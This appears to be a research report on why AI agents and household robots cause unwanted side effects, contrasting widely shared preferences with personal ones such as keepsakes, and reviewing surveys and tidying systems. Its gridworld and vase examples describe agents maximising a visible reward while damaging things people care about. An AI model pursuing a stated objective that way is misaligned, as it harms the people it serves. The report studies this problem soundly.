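# Near-universal and personal preferences as sources of unforeseen side effects from AI agents

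## What separates a preference nearly everyone shares from a personal one?

An AI agent is a program or robot that carries out tasks for someone. While it works, it also changes things that aren't part of the task, and researchers call these changes side effects. Most of them bother nobody, but this report is about the ones somebody minds. An agent can cause these without any hostile aim, just because it has no information about what people want left alone.

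An owner asks her household robot to clear a table that holds a dinner plate, a used tissue and a grey pebble. The plate should reach the kitchen in one piece and the tissue should go in the bin. The pebble comes from her late mother's garden, and losing it would upset her badly. Her request mentions none of this. A robot that had never met her could still handle the plate and the tissue correctly, because practically anyone would want the same. But if it relied on what people generally want, it would likely put the pebble in the bin or the garden.

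Almost everyone wants their plates left unbroken, so a robot can assume that a stranger has this near-universal preference. Wanting to keep a particular pebble is a personal preference (some papers call it "idiosyncratic"). Few other people share it, and no one could infer it from how people generally behave.

### Why an agent ignores what its instructions leave out

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the usual example, a robot that has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. Its designers build the robot to maximise a reward function, a numerical score that goes up only when the box arrives. The score is the same whether or not the vase breaks, so the robot will probably knock it over to save even a little time.

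*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) turns this into a simple test. An agent moves around a grid, gaining 50 points for reaching a goal square and losing 1 point for every step. A box blocks the direct route. Pushing it down is quicker but leaves it where the agent can never push it back, while a longer route pushes it sideways, which can be undone. The longer route takes two more steps, so it lowers the score the agent sees by two points. A second score, hidden from the agent, also deducts 5 points for a box stuck against a wall and 10 for a box stuck in a corner. The researchers ran two learning agents that were then recent, A2C and Rainbow, on this and similar grids. Both learned to collect the visible reward quite well but did poorly on the hidden score wherever the two scores differed. The researchers had expected this, since neither agent had any way to handle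 a preference it could not observe. They grant that the test is in a sense unfair to the agent, but argue that real tasks are likely to be unfair in the same way.

A designer could add a penalty for broken vases, and that would work for a single vase. But an agent could ruin many other things in a room, and Amodei and colleagues also mention electrical sockets and walls. They suggest the designer really meant something closer to "do this task, subject to common sense", and nobody has a formula for common sense.

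In *The First Law of Robotics*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) described a software agent that is told to bring disk use below 90 per cent and does so by deleting irreplaceable documents that nobody had backed up. They proposed a list of "dont-disturb" constraints that override orders. Before adding an action to its plan, the agent checks each of the action's effects against the list. If it finds a conflict, it must either avoid it, for example by copying the file to tape first, or drop the action. This protects only what someone thought to put on the list. Weld and Etzioni also noted that different users might have different notions of harm. They used this as an argument against engineering safe behaviour by hand, since the engineers would have to start again for each user.

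People leave things off such lists for an understandable reason. As Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, point out, a preference is easy to forget when the world already satisfies it. Nobody walks through a room of unbroken vases thinking about how much they want them unbroken. (The same authors argue that a robot could draw conclusions from finding the vases intact.)

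So the agent must get the missing knowledge from outside the instructions. Some of it can come from the agent's prior, meaning what it believes about a person's preferences before it has any evidence about that person. The rest has to come through elicitation, which means asking the person or inviting a choice, an example or a correction. A good prior is enough for the plate, but the robot needs some evidence about this owner to handle the pebble correctly. If nothing in the home supplies that evidence, somebody has to tell it.

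### Not knowing what will happen, and not knowing that anyone minds

Two different kinds of ignorance can lead a robot to break a plate. It may fail to predict that a wet plate will slip from its gripper, or it may predict the fall and the fragments accurately but not treat them as bad.

Amodei and colleagues make a similar distinction between causes of accidents. In some cases, the designer got the objective right, but the system acted on poor beliefs because its training data was thin or its model too crude. In others, the objective itself was wrong, and the harm would occur "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data". A rough test is to imagine giving the robot a flawless simulator of the physical world. This would solve the problem of the slippery plate but not that of the pebble, because the robot already knew the pebble would go into the bin and out with the rubbish.

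*Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) gives a small example of the same gap. A robot pushing a box may observe the scratch it leaves on a wall but have no information that the scratch is unwelcome, so it doesn't try to avoid the next one. The paper also describes self-driving cars in Boston, which stopped for seagulls that would not leave the road. The cars' aim of not hitting obstacles was fine, and surveying Bostonians' values would not have helped. The cars lacked the knowledge that edging forward would startle the birds, and the problem went away once engineers added it.

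A robot may break a plate because it does not know that plates break, or because it does not know that anyone cares. Often both are true, and an observer who sees only the broken plate cannot tell which was the cause. The distinction is still useful because the two problems need very different solutions. A robot can learn that plates break by dropping them or by watching a video of someone else dropping them, but this will not teach it whether anyone cares.

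### Prevalence is a scale

The two kinds of preference differ in one quantity, prevalence, which is the share *p* of people who would mind a given change. For a broken dinner plate, *p* is close to 1, and for the removal of a stray pebble, it is close to 0. If an agent has no other evidence about its owner, its best estimate of the chance that she minds is *p*. Relying on this estimate leads to a mistake in one home out of a hundred, whether *p* is 0.99 or 0.01. In the pebble example, the mistake occurs in the home where the owner minds losing it.

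The definition gives no cutoff for "near-universal", and many everyday preferences fall between near-universal and personal. A culture may share a custom that its neighbours lack, such as taking off one's shoes at the door. A single household may have fixed ideas about which drawer the remote control belongs in. Researchers can measure where particular changes fall in this range. Saisubramanian and colleagues cite both individual and cultural differences as reasons why designers find it hard to specify preferences in advance, and they list cultural differences between a development team and its users as a source of side effects discovered only after release.

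So *p* means little until we say whose preferences it counts. All four members of a family may share a preference about the remote control that is rare in their city. A robot that starts with a prior about the city therefore has to learn the household's preferences. *RobotAgentBench* (2026), a set of test tasks for household robots, supplies this information. Its tidying task includes a "household memory" that specifies where belongings go and how the household sorts its waste, and another task includes the information that someone called Emma needs her wallet and power bank when she works away from home. This is a sensible way to test whether a robot can act on local facts, but how the robot would learn them is a separate problem.

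### A rare preference can be a strong one

The share of people who hold a preference doesn't show how much each of them would mind if it were violated. People can easily mistake "hardly anyone would care about this" for "it hardly matters", even though the few who care may care a great deal.

A made-up example shows why that is a mistake. Suppose 99 owners in 100 mind a broken plate, and each counts it as a loss of 1. Suppose only one owner in 200 minds losing a pebble from the table, but counts it as a loss of 200. A robot then does 0.99 units of harm on average by breaking a plate and 1.00 by throwing out a pebble. The averages are nearly equal, but all the harm from throwing out pebbles falls on one owner in 200, who gets no warning of it.

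Philosophers who write about sentimental value think some real preferences are that lopsided. In *Sentimental Value*, Fletcher (2009) holds that an object has such value because of its relations, for instance that a friend gave it or that its owner acquired it during a significant experience. He offers two tests of how much it matters: owners would refuse to swap it for something that gave them the same pleasure or comfort, or even somewhat more, and if they did give it up for some greater good, they could still reasonably regret the loss. He concedes that most people would part with such an object for enough in return. He also notes that people cherish some objects that make them sad, such as those of a dead spouse, so watching what an owner enjoys using may not reveal everything they treasure.

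Fletcher argues from cases, without measurements. The philosopher Gaïa Vu Ngoc offers a little data in *On Sentimental Value* (Blog of the APA, 2025), citing a study that asked people which three items they would save from a burning house. Many chose papers, money or a computer, but about a third of the answers were sentimental items such as photographs, gifts and heirlooms. Since people were choosing from everything they owned, this is fair evidence that sentimental attachment can be strong. But the figure is a share of answers, so we can't use it to estimate how many people would grieve over a particular kind of object.

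### Almost everyone wants their keepsakes kept

The contrast between the plate and the pebble depends partly on how we describe the robot's mistake. Few people would mind the robot "throwing out a pebble", but nearly everyone would mind it "throwing out a memento of someone's dead mother", even though both phrases describe the same event.

The pebble is a keepsake, an object whose value to its owner comes from its history. Windsor, in *Keepsakes*, a philosophical chapter on such objects, uses a pebble too: one from a beach may be a treasured reminder of a holiday, and to anyone who does not know the story it looks like any other pebble. As a rule a replacement is no good either, because the replacement was never on that beach. (Windsor allows an exception for two old prints of a photograph that have always shared an album, where either would do.)

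One can write the chance that an owner minds losing an object of this sort, roughly, as a product:

chance she minds ≈ (chance that it is a keepsake) × (chance that she minds losing a keepsake)

For a pebble on a table, the product is small because the first factor is tiny; the second is close to 1. The robot that throws the pebble away may have an excellent understanding of what people value, including that they treasure reminders of their parents, but it has no information about where this pebble came from.

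*EgoAsk* (Hu, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for teaching household robots about their owners' things. It defines "personalized object knowledge" as covering user-specific facts and preferences: who owns an object, what they use it for and where they keep it. For example, if a person says "put my cup back", the robot may recognise every cup in the room and still be unable to tell which one she means or where it goes. Wanting one's own cup back in its usual place is common, but which cup and which place differ from person to person. The paper argues that current models cannot reliably infer such details from an object's appearance.

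Some personal preferences can be explained as a widely shared preference combined with facts about a particular person. This helps a robot only if the shared preference narrows down what the person might want. "People treasure things that connect them with those they love" does this, because it gives the robot a reason to treat an odd, useless object on a bedside table differently from the same object on a pavement, and it suggests what to ask. "Everyone wants their own wishes respected" is also true, and would cover every personal preference if the wishes counted as facts about the person, but it doesn't help a robot work out what those wishes are. If an owner wants her books shelved by colour simply because she likes it, her preference is purely personal, since no broader one would have led the robot to suspect it.

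The general preference also has limits. Windsor writes that "most of us" keep such things, and the Blog of the APA essay says we all do, but neither claim is based on a count. Windsor also cites evidence that cultures differ in how much people value objects for their connection with particular persons. "Almost everyone" is a reasonable working assumption, though perhaps a little less safe than the one about plates.

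Amodei and colleagues suggest that an imaginary office-cleaning robot should throw out things that are unlikely to belong to anyone and put aside things that might. It should therefore treat a stray candy wrapper differently from a stray phone, which looks like property. This rule of thumb fails for a pebble that someone wants to keep, because the pebble looks like trash. The preference behind the rule, that people want their belongings back, still holds in that case, but the robot has trouble recognizing that the pebble belongs to someone.

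### The vacuum cleaner in Changwon

A real accident shows the same structure with the parts arranged differently. Early in 2015, a 52-year-old woman in Changwon, South Korea, turned on her robot vacuum cleaner and lay down on the floor for a nap. The machine began to suck in her hair. According to CBS News' *Woman rescued from vacuum-bot attack* (2015), she could not switch it off and called the emergency services from the floor, and it took four firefighters to free her. She lost some hair but was otherwise all right. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, reported that the machine had apparently mistaken the hair for dust. The vacuum is often described as a Roomba, including by Saisubramanian and colleagues, but Crowe's *Fire Department Rescues Woman Attacked by Robot Vacuum* (2015) carries a correction noting that iRobot, which makes the Roomba, said the vacuum was not one of its models.

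Almost nobody wants a vacuum cleaner to swallow their hair, and the designers certainly shared that preference. But where people rest varies from place to place. According to CBS News, many middle-aged and older South Koreans prefer to rest on the floor, and Western beds became widely available there only in the 1990s. In a home where people nap on sofas, a machine that treats whatever it meets on the floor as dirt may run for years without hurting anyone. Asking this owner whether she minded having her hair pulled would therefore have been pointless, but asking whether anyone in the house slept on the floor might have prevented the accident.

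In that respect her nap is like the pebble's origin, because both are local facts that turn a harmless action into one that almost anyone would object to. They differ in whether a machine's sensors could detect them. Better sensors could have detected her head on the floor, and either those or a motor that cuts out when something long winds round the brush would have protected her, even if the robot had no information about Korean customs. The pebble's history leaves no mark on the pebble, so a better camera would not reveal it.

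## How much do people agree about what should be left alone?

Probably nearly everyone minds a broken plate and hardly anyone minds a missing pebble. To check this, a researcher would have to ask many people how much they would mind each change and then measure how far their answers agree. Psychologists have a standard method for measuring agreement, which they have used on matters of taste, such as which faces are attractive. The method works just as well for changes like these.

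### Splitting a score into shared and private parts

Suppose four people score how much they would mind losing a plate or a pebble, from 0 (not at all) to 10 (terribly), and score both again a week later. The scores are invented.

| Person | Plate, week 1 | Plate, week 2 | Pebble, week 1 | Pebble, week 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 8 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| Ben | 9 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Chloe | 7 | 9 | 0 | 2 |
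| Dev | 8 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Average | 8 | 8 | 3 | 3 |

Each score is the sum of five parts:

rating = overall mean + object effect + rater effect + rater-by-object effect + noise

The overall mean is 5.5. The plate averages 8 and the pebble 3, so their object effects, the shared part of the scores, are +2.5 and −2.5. Ana's scores average 8.5, which gives her a rater effect of +3, while the other three average 4.5, so each of them has a rater effect of −1. Based on these effects, one would expect Ana to give the pebble 5.5 − 2.5 + 3 = 6. She gives it 9, and the extra 3 points are her rater-by-object effect, or private taste. She minds losing this pebble more than anyone could predict from how people feel about pebbles and how high she generally scores things. Noise covers whatever changes from one week to the next, such as Ben's plate score falling from 9 to 7.

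We need the second week of scores to tell Ana's attachment from a scoring mistake, and her score is still 9 that week. Ben seems to care more about plates than Chloe does in week 1, but they swap scores in week 2, so that difference was noise. A single round of scores combines private taste and noise, and no calculation can separate them.

Analysis of variance then estimates how much each part contributes to the spread of the scores. For this table it gives 10.5 for objects, 7.5 for rater-by-object effects, 0 for raters and 1 for noise. Raters get 0 because Ana's average is no higher than one strong attachment would make it. Private taste, measured by the rater-by-object effects, accounts for 7.5 / (7.5 + 10.5), or about 42 per cent, of the spread that is not noise.

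The pebble's average of 3 is misleading, since nobody gave it a 3. Three of the four people hardly care about it, and the fourth cares a great deal. A robot that knew only the averages would treat the pebble as something people care about slightly.

### What happened when a psychologist tried this on faces

In *Once More*, Hönekopp (2006) applied the method to faces because he thought his colleagues were misreading their data. They often wrote that people agree about who is attractive, relying on Cronbach's alpha, a statistic that indicates how closely one group's average scores would match those of another group of the same size. With enough judges, the averages match well even if the judges barely agree. Hönekopp calculates that 80 judges whose scores correlate at only 0.10 with one another would produce an alpha of 0.90. Anyone surveying robot owners could make the same mistake, because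 a survey average can be very stable and still be a poor guide to a particular owner.

In his first experiment, about 30 people in Germany scored photographs of 77 faces from 1 to 7 twice, a week apart. Shared taste made up 34 per cent of the total variance, private taste 33 per cent and noise 18 per cent. Private taste therefore made up 49 per cent of the variance that remained after removing noise and the rater effect. That share was 56 per cent in a second experiment, with Asian, Black and white faces and judges, and 44 per cent in a third, in which 100 students scored 54 faces.

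Hönekopp was unsure whether to count the rater effect as taste. A judge who gives everyone low scores may like the faces less, or may just be sparing with high numbers. If the effect does count as taste, the private share in the three experiments rises to between 57 and 65 per cent. He found that judges who gave higher scores also tended to look at the faces for longer, which suggests that the effect at least partly reflects how much they liked them. The same doubt would arise with an owner who scores every possible loss at 9 out of 10.

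He then repeated the calculation on subsets of the faces. The private share averaged 84 per cent among faces of middling attractiveness and 35 per cent among the most and least attractive faces taken together. The judges' private tastes were about equally strong in both subsets (a variance of 0.64 against 0.68), but the shared variance rose from 0.13 to 1.26 because the second subset contained faces that almost everybody ranked far apart.

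So the level of agreement about faces varies, and it will vary for households too. People surveyed about laptops and used tissues would agree a lot, but the same people would agree much less about pebbles, shells and old ticket stubs. A designer therefore needs agreement figures for particular changes.

In *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016) applied Hönekopp's method to abstract artworks and found that private taste was particularly strong for them. Neuroscience News' *Why Beauty Really is in the Eye of the Beholder* describes a study of twins that put agreement between two people's preferences for faces at about 50 per cent. Even identical twins disagreed, and the researchers attributed most of the disagreement to each person's own experiences. This is compatible with the idea that private attachments come from personal experiences,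 though liking a face is very different from being attached to a dead mother's pebble.

People who live together may also share more of their tastes than strangers do. According to Mind Hacks' *Social influences on the beautiful face* (2008), the psychologists Bronstad and Russell found that friends and relatives agree more than strangers about which faces are attractive. If the same is true of belongings, some preferences that look personal in a survey of a whole city are shared within a household, and what a robot learns from one member partly applies to the others.

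### How common is common sense?

A designer who wants a robot to do its task "subject to common sense" assumes that people have roughly the same common sense. Whiting and Watts (2024), in *A framework for quantifying individual and collective common sense*, measured whether they do. They collected 4,407 short claims and recruited 2,046 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each person saw 50 claims picked at random, so each claim had about 23 raters. For every claim, people said whether they agreed with it and whether they thought most other people would.

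The two answers feed into a score for each claim. If a share *s* of the raters agree, then

consensus = 2 × |*s* − ½|

which is 0 when people split evenly and 1 when they all give the same answer. Awareness is the share of raters who correctly predict what the majority thinks. The claim's "commonsensicality" is the square root of consensus times awareness. Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025), in *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, work through the claim "Experience is imperative to run a country". Of its 22 raters, 19 agreed and 21 expected others to agree, so consensus is 0.73, awareness is 0.95 and the overall score is 0.83.

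People agreed most on plain, factual claims about the physical world. Nguyen and colleagues report from the same data that facts scored an average of 9.38 points higher than opinions on a scale of 0 to 100. In *Whiting and Watts (2024)*, a set of slides on the original paper, Liu (2024) lists technology, natural science and geography among the subjects with more agreement, and philosophy, social science and religion among those with less. Age, education and political leaning made little difference to how closely a person's answers matched the majority's, but people who were good at reading others' emotions matched it more closely.

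This is encouraging for one of a household robot's two kinds of ignorance. People tend to agree on things like what happens to a dropped plate. They agree less on how to live with other people, and presumably on how to keep a house.

Whiting and Watts also asked how many people share whole sets of beliefs. They took 50 claims, used a statistical model to fill in the answers people had not given, and looked for groups whose members answered alike. By Liu's account, about 8 per cent of people gave the same answers on a quarter of the claims, and almost nobody matched on half of them. A robot could in principle be right about every majority preference in a home and still be wrong about most owners on at least one question, because few people agree with the majority on all fifty.

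That result is weaker evidence against shared preferences than it seems. Of the 4,407 claims, which came from seven sources, 1,377 were from political campaign emails and books of aphorisms. One of the aphorisms was "Eighty percent of success is showing up", and 12 of its 21 raters agreed with it. Disagreement about a line like that has no bearing on whether people agree about plates. As with Hönekopp's subsets, the level of agreement depends on which items are included, and a collection with more claims about crockery would have made common sense look more widely shared.

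### A high score for throwing out the pebble

The consensus formula gives a high score to agreement in either direction, which is awkward for anyone worried about side effects. If 99 people in 100 mind a broken plate, consensus is 0.98. If one person in 200 minds losing a pebble from the table, the other 199 agree that it doesn't matter, and consensus is 0.99. Awareness would also be high, since most people would guess correctly that most others don't care. "It is fine to throw away a stray pebble" would therefore score very high as common sense, even though the pebble might be a keepsake.

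Small samples add to the problem. With 23 randomly chosen raters, a preference that one person in 200 holds would be missed about nine times out of ten. A unanimous vote of 23 is also not enough to show that a preference is near-universal, because even if about one person in eight disagreed, there would be a 5 per cent chance of drawing 23 who all agreed. To be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one person in 100 dissents, a researcher would need about 300 randomly chosen people to all give the same answer. The data can therefore identify which kinds of claim attract agreement, but 23 raters are too few to distinguish a prevalence of 0.9 from one of 0.99 for any single claim. If a robot cleared a table every day in a thousand homes, 100 owners would be unhappy at the lower prevalence and 10 at the higher.

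### What people tolerate, and what they ask for

Agreeing that a claim is true is different from minding what a robot does. *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping* (2021) reports a survey that comes closer to measuring the second. The researchers recruited 500 people on Mechanical Turk, tested their English and their familiarity with AI, and invited 300 of them, all over 30, to the main survey. It covered two domains, one of them involving a household robot, and included only side effects that don't threaten anyone's safety. People rated their tolerance of these side effects from 1 to 5 and chose the statement that best described their attitude.

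About 52 per cent of those who answered about the household robot said the side effects did not affect their trust in its abilities. Another 34 per cent said their trust might suffer if nobody reduced the side effects over time. The researchers concluded that tolerance varies with the person and the severity of the effect, and that people will generally put up with mild side effects but would like as few as possible.

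Most people seem to want fewer side effects, but they differ in how strongly they want this. A robot that takes an extra ten minutes to avoid scuffing a wall would please some of these people and exasperate others. But the percentages measure trust in a machine's abilities, which is not quite the same as how much people mind the damage. Someone can be quite sure that a robot will finish the vacuuming and still be annoyed that it scuffed the skirting board. Some of the variation in tolerance could also be noise, and checking this would require people to score the same case twice.

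In principle, letting people handle a robot can reveal more than asking them to imagine one. In *Automatic estimation and evaluation of multi-objective human preferences for Learning from Demonstration*, Hertel, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had people teach household tasks to a robot arm at the University of Massachusetts Lowell. Each participant first demonstrated one task, such as putting a dish into a dishwasher. Over several rounds, the arm adjusted its motion towards what the person seemed to prefer. The participant then demonstrated another task, such as closing the dishwasher, and the arm tried to start from the preferences it had already estimated.

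Those preferences did not carry over well. People wanted different motion for different tasks, especially in how smooth it was, and they also differed from one another. They also wanted the arm to move much more smoothly than they had shown it. This is a reason not to infer preferences directly from behaviour, since an owner who throws her own plates into the dishwasher may not want a robot to do the same. However, the tasks were short, and the study was about how people want a job done, not about which changes they want left unmade. Hertel's example of a personal preference, driving on the left or the right, is also odd, because nearly everyone in a given country agrees about it.

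People who ask for the same thing may mean different things by it. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analysed 1,500 answers from people in 75 countries who had described, in a few sentences, how an AI language model should behave. Truthfulness was the most frequent request, at 49 per cent, and most other values were each requested by fewer than a quarter of people. Of those who wanted truthfulness, some wanted claims with sources, some wanted expert opinion, and some wanted the model to include unpopular views. People also disagreed openly about how human-like a model and how strict its safety restrictions should be.

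The 49 per cent figure is probably an underestimate of how many people object to falsehoods. The researchers describe the answers, which averaged about 40 words, as "top of mind", and people tend not to mention what they take for granted. Asked to describe the ideal cleaning robot, few would think to write "doesn't smash the plates". A survey of this kind will therefore undercount the most widely shared preferences. Coding the answers also required judgment, and two people who independently sorted a sample reached an agreement score of 0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

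The finding about hidden differences doesn't depend on the exact percentages, and it also applies at home. Nearly everyone would say they want a tidy kitchen, but one person means clear worktops and another means having everything within reach. In MessySurfaces, a collection of photographs of untidy surfaces, annotators reached 67 per cent agreement on how to tidy them.

### Which household preferences are near-universal?

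Calling any household preference near-universal still relies partly on inference. The case is strongest when the harm follows from physical facts that hardly anyone disputes and doesn't depend on the owner's taste or history. For example, a broken plate no longer holds food, whoever owns it. The same reasoning covers injuries, floods, fires and the destruction of things in daily use, such as a phone or a pair of glasses. A robot can reasonably assume that a stranger wants to avoid all of these, though a figure of 0.99 for them would be an estimate rather than a measurement.

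The case for assuming that people agree is much weaker for where things go, what counts as tidy, how a robot should move and how much scuffing is acceptable. The surveys found that people differ in how well they tolerate mild side effects and in how they prefer robots to move, so the majority view will be wrong for many owners. Surveys also can't be used to identify which pebbles in a particular home are keepsakes.

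All of this evidence comes from a narrow range of people. Whiting and Watts drew their raters from English-speaking residents of the United States, with an average age of 44. They found that demographic differences mattered little, but they compared only Americans on one website, and Penn Today, their university's news service, described a study across cultures as a logical next step. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale drew on a far wider range of countries, but all their respondents were online workers who wrote in English, and the data included large samples built to match the British and American populations.

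Hönekopp's second experiment is a small exception, because its Asian and Black judges were all born outside Germany and had lived there for two years on average. With these judges and a more varied set of faces, the private share rose from 49 to 56 per cent, which is less than one might have expected. Cultures may differ more about belongings, since people everywhere look at faces but not everyone sleeps on the floor, keeps shoes out of the house or washes plastic bags to reuse them.

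An American sample is probably good enough for the plate, since the argument about plates doesn't depend on people being American. For habits that may vary by country, prevalence could be very different in Changwon than in Chicago, and a designer who has data only from Chicago should treat the Changwon figure as unknown.

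## How can a machine learn shared preferences without asking, and what does it miss?

No survey could cover every object a household robot will encounter, but people's writing and pictures of their homes already provide a lot of evidence about what they want. Researchers can pay online crowdworkers to fill some of the gaps. Designers can turn all this evidence into a prior before the robot enters anyone's home.

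Sarch, Fang and colleagues (2022) point out in *TIDEE* that a fact in words is easy to add or change, since one sentence can state that a lamp belongs on the bed stand. But pictures carry detail that people rarely write down, for example that tall yellow IKEA lamps tend to stand on the floor while shorter ones go beside the bed.

*EgoNormia* (2025), which tests whether AI models agree with people about social norms in physical settings, argues that the web contains few examples of people reasoning about such norms, a gap that affects both text and pictures. People mostly learn these norms by trying things and seeing how others react, and they rarely write about having followed one, such as not breaking the neighbours' plates.

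### Where things usually go

Early systems learned where objects belong. In *Housekeep*, Kant, Ramachandran and colleagues (2022) showed 372 Mechanical Turk workers an object and a room, such as a salt shaker and a kitchen. The workers sorted the room's furniture and surfaces into places where the object is found before tidying, places where it is found after tidying, and places where it is hardly ever found. The collection covers 1,799 objects in 268 categories, and ten people judged each pairing of a category with a type of room. A place counts as correct if more than half of them said the object belongs there after tidying.

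A simulated robot then had to tidy houses without being told which objects were out of place. To choose a destination, it split the problem in two:

P(room and place, given the object) = P(room, given the object) × P(place, given the object and the room)

The researchers used RoBERTa, an early language model, to turn the names of objects and places into lists of numbers. They then trained a small network on the crowd's judgments to bring the numbers for each object close to those for its proper place. When this system ranked places within a room for kinds of object it had not trained on, it scored 0.81 on a measure where random guessing scored 0.46. The researchers also tested RoBERTa without the crowd's judgments by having it fill in the blank in sentences about where people usually put things, and it scored 0.42, slightly worse than guessing. So in 2022, text alone was a poor guide to where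 things belong, but it helped extend the crowd's judgments to new objects.

The whole robot did much worse than its ranking system, placing 30 per cent of objects correctly when it had trained on that kind of object and 23 per cent when it had not. Some of the failures came from searching the house badly, so Kant and colleagues also ran an ideal version that had a full map and the crowd's answers. It put every object where the majority wanted it, but on average only about 65 per cent of the annotators agreed with each placement. Even a robot that always judged the majority correctly would therefore go against the preferences of roughly one person in three, at least on matters like which cupboard the crackers go in.

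TIDEE, a system from Sarch and colleagues, learned from simulated houses that designers had already furnished. It spots objects that look out of place, works out where such things normally go and carries them there. Human raters preferred its choices 54.3 per cent of the time over those of a rule that puts each object in the most common place for its kind. That is only a little more than half, so most of what TIDEE had learned about placement may be which places are most common. What it had learned was easy to change, though. Alarm clocks in the houses often stand on desks, and TIDEE initially gave three such clocks a probability of about 0.1 of being out of place. After a little extra training on one sentence about alarm clocks on desks, the probabilities rose to between 0.62 and 0.76.

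### The Lego sports car

Putting an object in the wrong cupboard is a nuisance, but a robot that takes things apart or throws them out can do irreversible damage. *Toward Grounded Commonsense Reasoning* (Kwon, Hu and colleagues, 2023) considers a robot that has to tidy a desk on which someone has built an elaborate Lego sports car. Most people would leave the car alone, though they might well put away a toy car that a toddler had made from a few big blocks. The words "toy car" could describe either, and in the paper's example a bag hides part of the car from the robot's camera.

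Their system combines GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, with a vision-language model, which answers questions about images. It works in five steps:

1. The vision-language model describes the desk. In the experiments this description was only a list of objects, and the researchers supplied the correct names.
2. GPT-4 considers how one ought to tidy each object. It might reason that a car somebody built should stay on display, while an ordinary toy should go away. It then writes a yes-or-no question that would settle the matter, such as whether the car is made of Lego.
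3. GPT-4 chooses the most useful camera angle from front, back, left, right and top, and the robot takes a close-up from there.
4. The vision-language model answers the question from the close-up, and the system adds the answer to its notes. It can repeat steps 2 to 4 to learn more.
5. GPT-4 reads the notes and picks an action from a list. It leaves the Lego car as it is.

The same procedure throws away a browning, half-eaten banana and keeps an unopened can of yerba mate.

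The owner doesn't have to answer any questions, because the robot looks for the answers in photographs. This works for the car because its history is visible. Its thousand small bricks suggest that someone spent hours on it, and nearly everyone minds losing something they spent hours on. The method would not help with the pebble, because a photograph can't show its history. The instructions to GPT-4 rule out questions that can't be answered from a picture, such as whether anyone is currently using the object. The method therefore lets a robot apply shared preferences to more objects, but only those whose relevant facts are visible.

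### How much did looking closer help?

To test the system, Kwon and colleagues built MessySurfaces, a set of photographs of 70 real surfaces, most of them office desks. It covers 308 objects, each with one wide photograph of the scene and five close-ups. For every object, a language model wrote five possible states and a way of tidying each. A cup, for example, might be clean, full, stained, cracked or holding pens. Five annotators looked at the photographs and chose the best option, and the majority's choice became the correct answer. (The researchers dropped 16 other objects because most annotators thought none of the options fitted.)

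They compared the full system with three simpler ones after five rounds of questions. The gains are averaged over two versions, one where the vision-language model answered the questions and one where a person did.

| Simpler system | Gain in accuracy from the full system | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Asks no questions and takes no close-ups | 27.7% | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Asks plain factual questions, such as the colour of a cup | 5% | No (p > 0.05) |
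| Asks questions but sees only the wide photograph | 6% | No (p > 0.05) |

The paper's headline figure, an average improvement of 12.9 per cent, is the mean of these three gains. Most of it comes from the first, which was measured against a weak baseline. The system that asked no questions had only the list of object names, so it had to decide what to do with a "cup" without any information about whether the cup was dirty. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that looking at objects works better than guessing from their names. It gives much weaker evidence that questions about what people would want work better than questions about colour, or that moving the camera improves the final decision.

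Other measurements suggest that the individual parts work. People rated the system's questions as more useful and relevant than the plain factual ones. They also judged that 35.5 per cent more of the questions could be answered from the close-ups GPT-4 chose than from the wide photograph. But the vision-language model often got the answers wrong. The better of the two versions tested was right about 52 per cent of the time from the wide photograph and 56 per cent from the close-up. Both versions date from 2023, so these results may well be out of date.

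The researchers also tried the system on a real robot arm with 11 objects chosen so that the sensible action would be obvious. When a person answered the questions instead of the vision-language model, the system did as well as a human looking at everything directly.

MessySurfaces was harder, even for people. A human who could see all the photographs still chose the "wrong" option often enough to puzzle the researchers. They suspected that some objects have no single right treatment, since the annotators had agreed with one another only 67 per cent of the time. If so, a better camera or language model would not eliminate these errors, because the missing information is about the owner.

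### The seven questions

Kwon and colleagues ran a small follow-up to check this. In the main text of their paper, they describe adding personal information to eight questions and report an average improvement of 86 per cent. This appears to be strong evidence that knowing a little about the owner helps a lot.

The test described in the appendix scored only seven questions. The researchers picked nine questions on which the human and the system had made the same mistake, and asked one participant whether missing information about preferences could explain each mistake and, if so, what the preference might be. The participant thought it could in eight cases. The researchers used one of these to adjust their instructions to GPT-4 and scored the other seven. The system had started with all seven wrong, so an improvement of 86 per cent corresponds to getting six right. A method with a 50 per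 cent chance of correcting each answer would get at least six of the seven right about once in 16 tries.

The participant suggested what somebody might have wanted, given the answer most annotators had chosen, rather than reporting the owners' own preferences. They suggested that some dust is acceptable on a games controller and that no sign of dirt is acceptable on a keyboard. Different owners could hold these views, but each preference pointed towards the majority's answer, which the researchers still counted as correct. The follow-up shows that GPT-4 could act on a stated preference, but not how much better a robot would serve a real owner whose wishes differ from the majority's.

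### Knowing a norm and noticing that it applies

Models have become far more capable since then, and newer tests involve more than choosing from a list. In *NormAct*, Zhao, Song and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro a view of a simulated scene and an everyday goal, and asked for a sequence of actions. In each of the 550 scenes, the model could reach the goal while either respecting or breaking a social norm. Some of the norms matter in a home, such as washing used dishes, turning off taps and respecting other people's belongings, while others concern streets and queues. The instructions never mentioned the norm, but the scene contained evidence that it applied.

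Across the three models, the plans reached the goal 67.4 per cent of the time and followed the norm 24.7 per cent of the time. This resembles the old gridworld result, in which agents did well on the score they could see and badly on the hidden one. But these models had learned from enormous amounts of human text, and they complied more often when the researchers reminded them of a broad category, such as traffic rules. Stating the exact rule raised compliance further.

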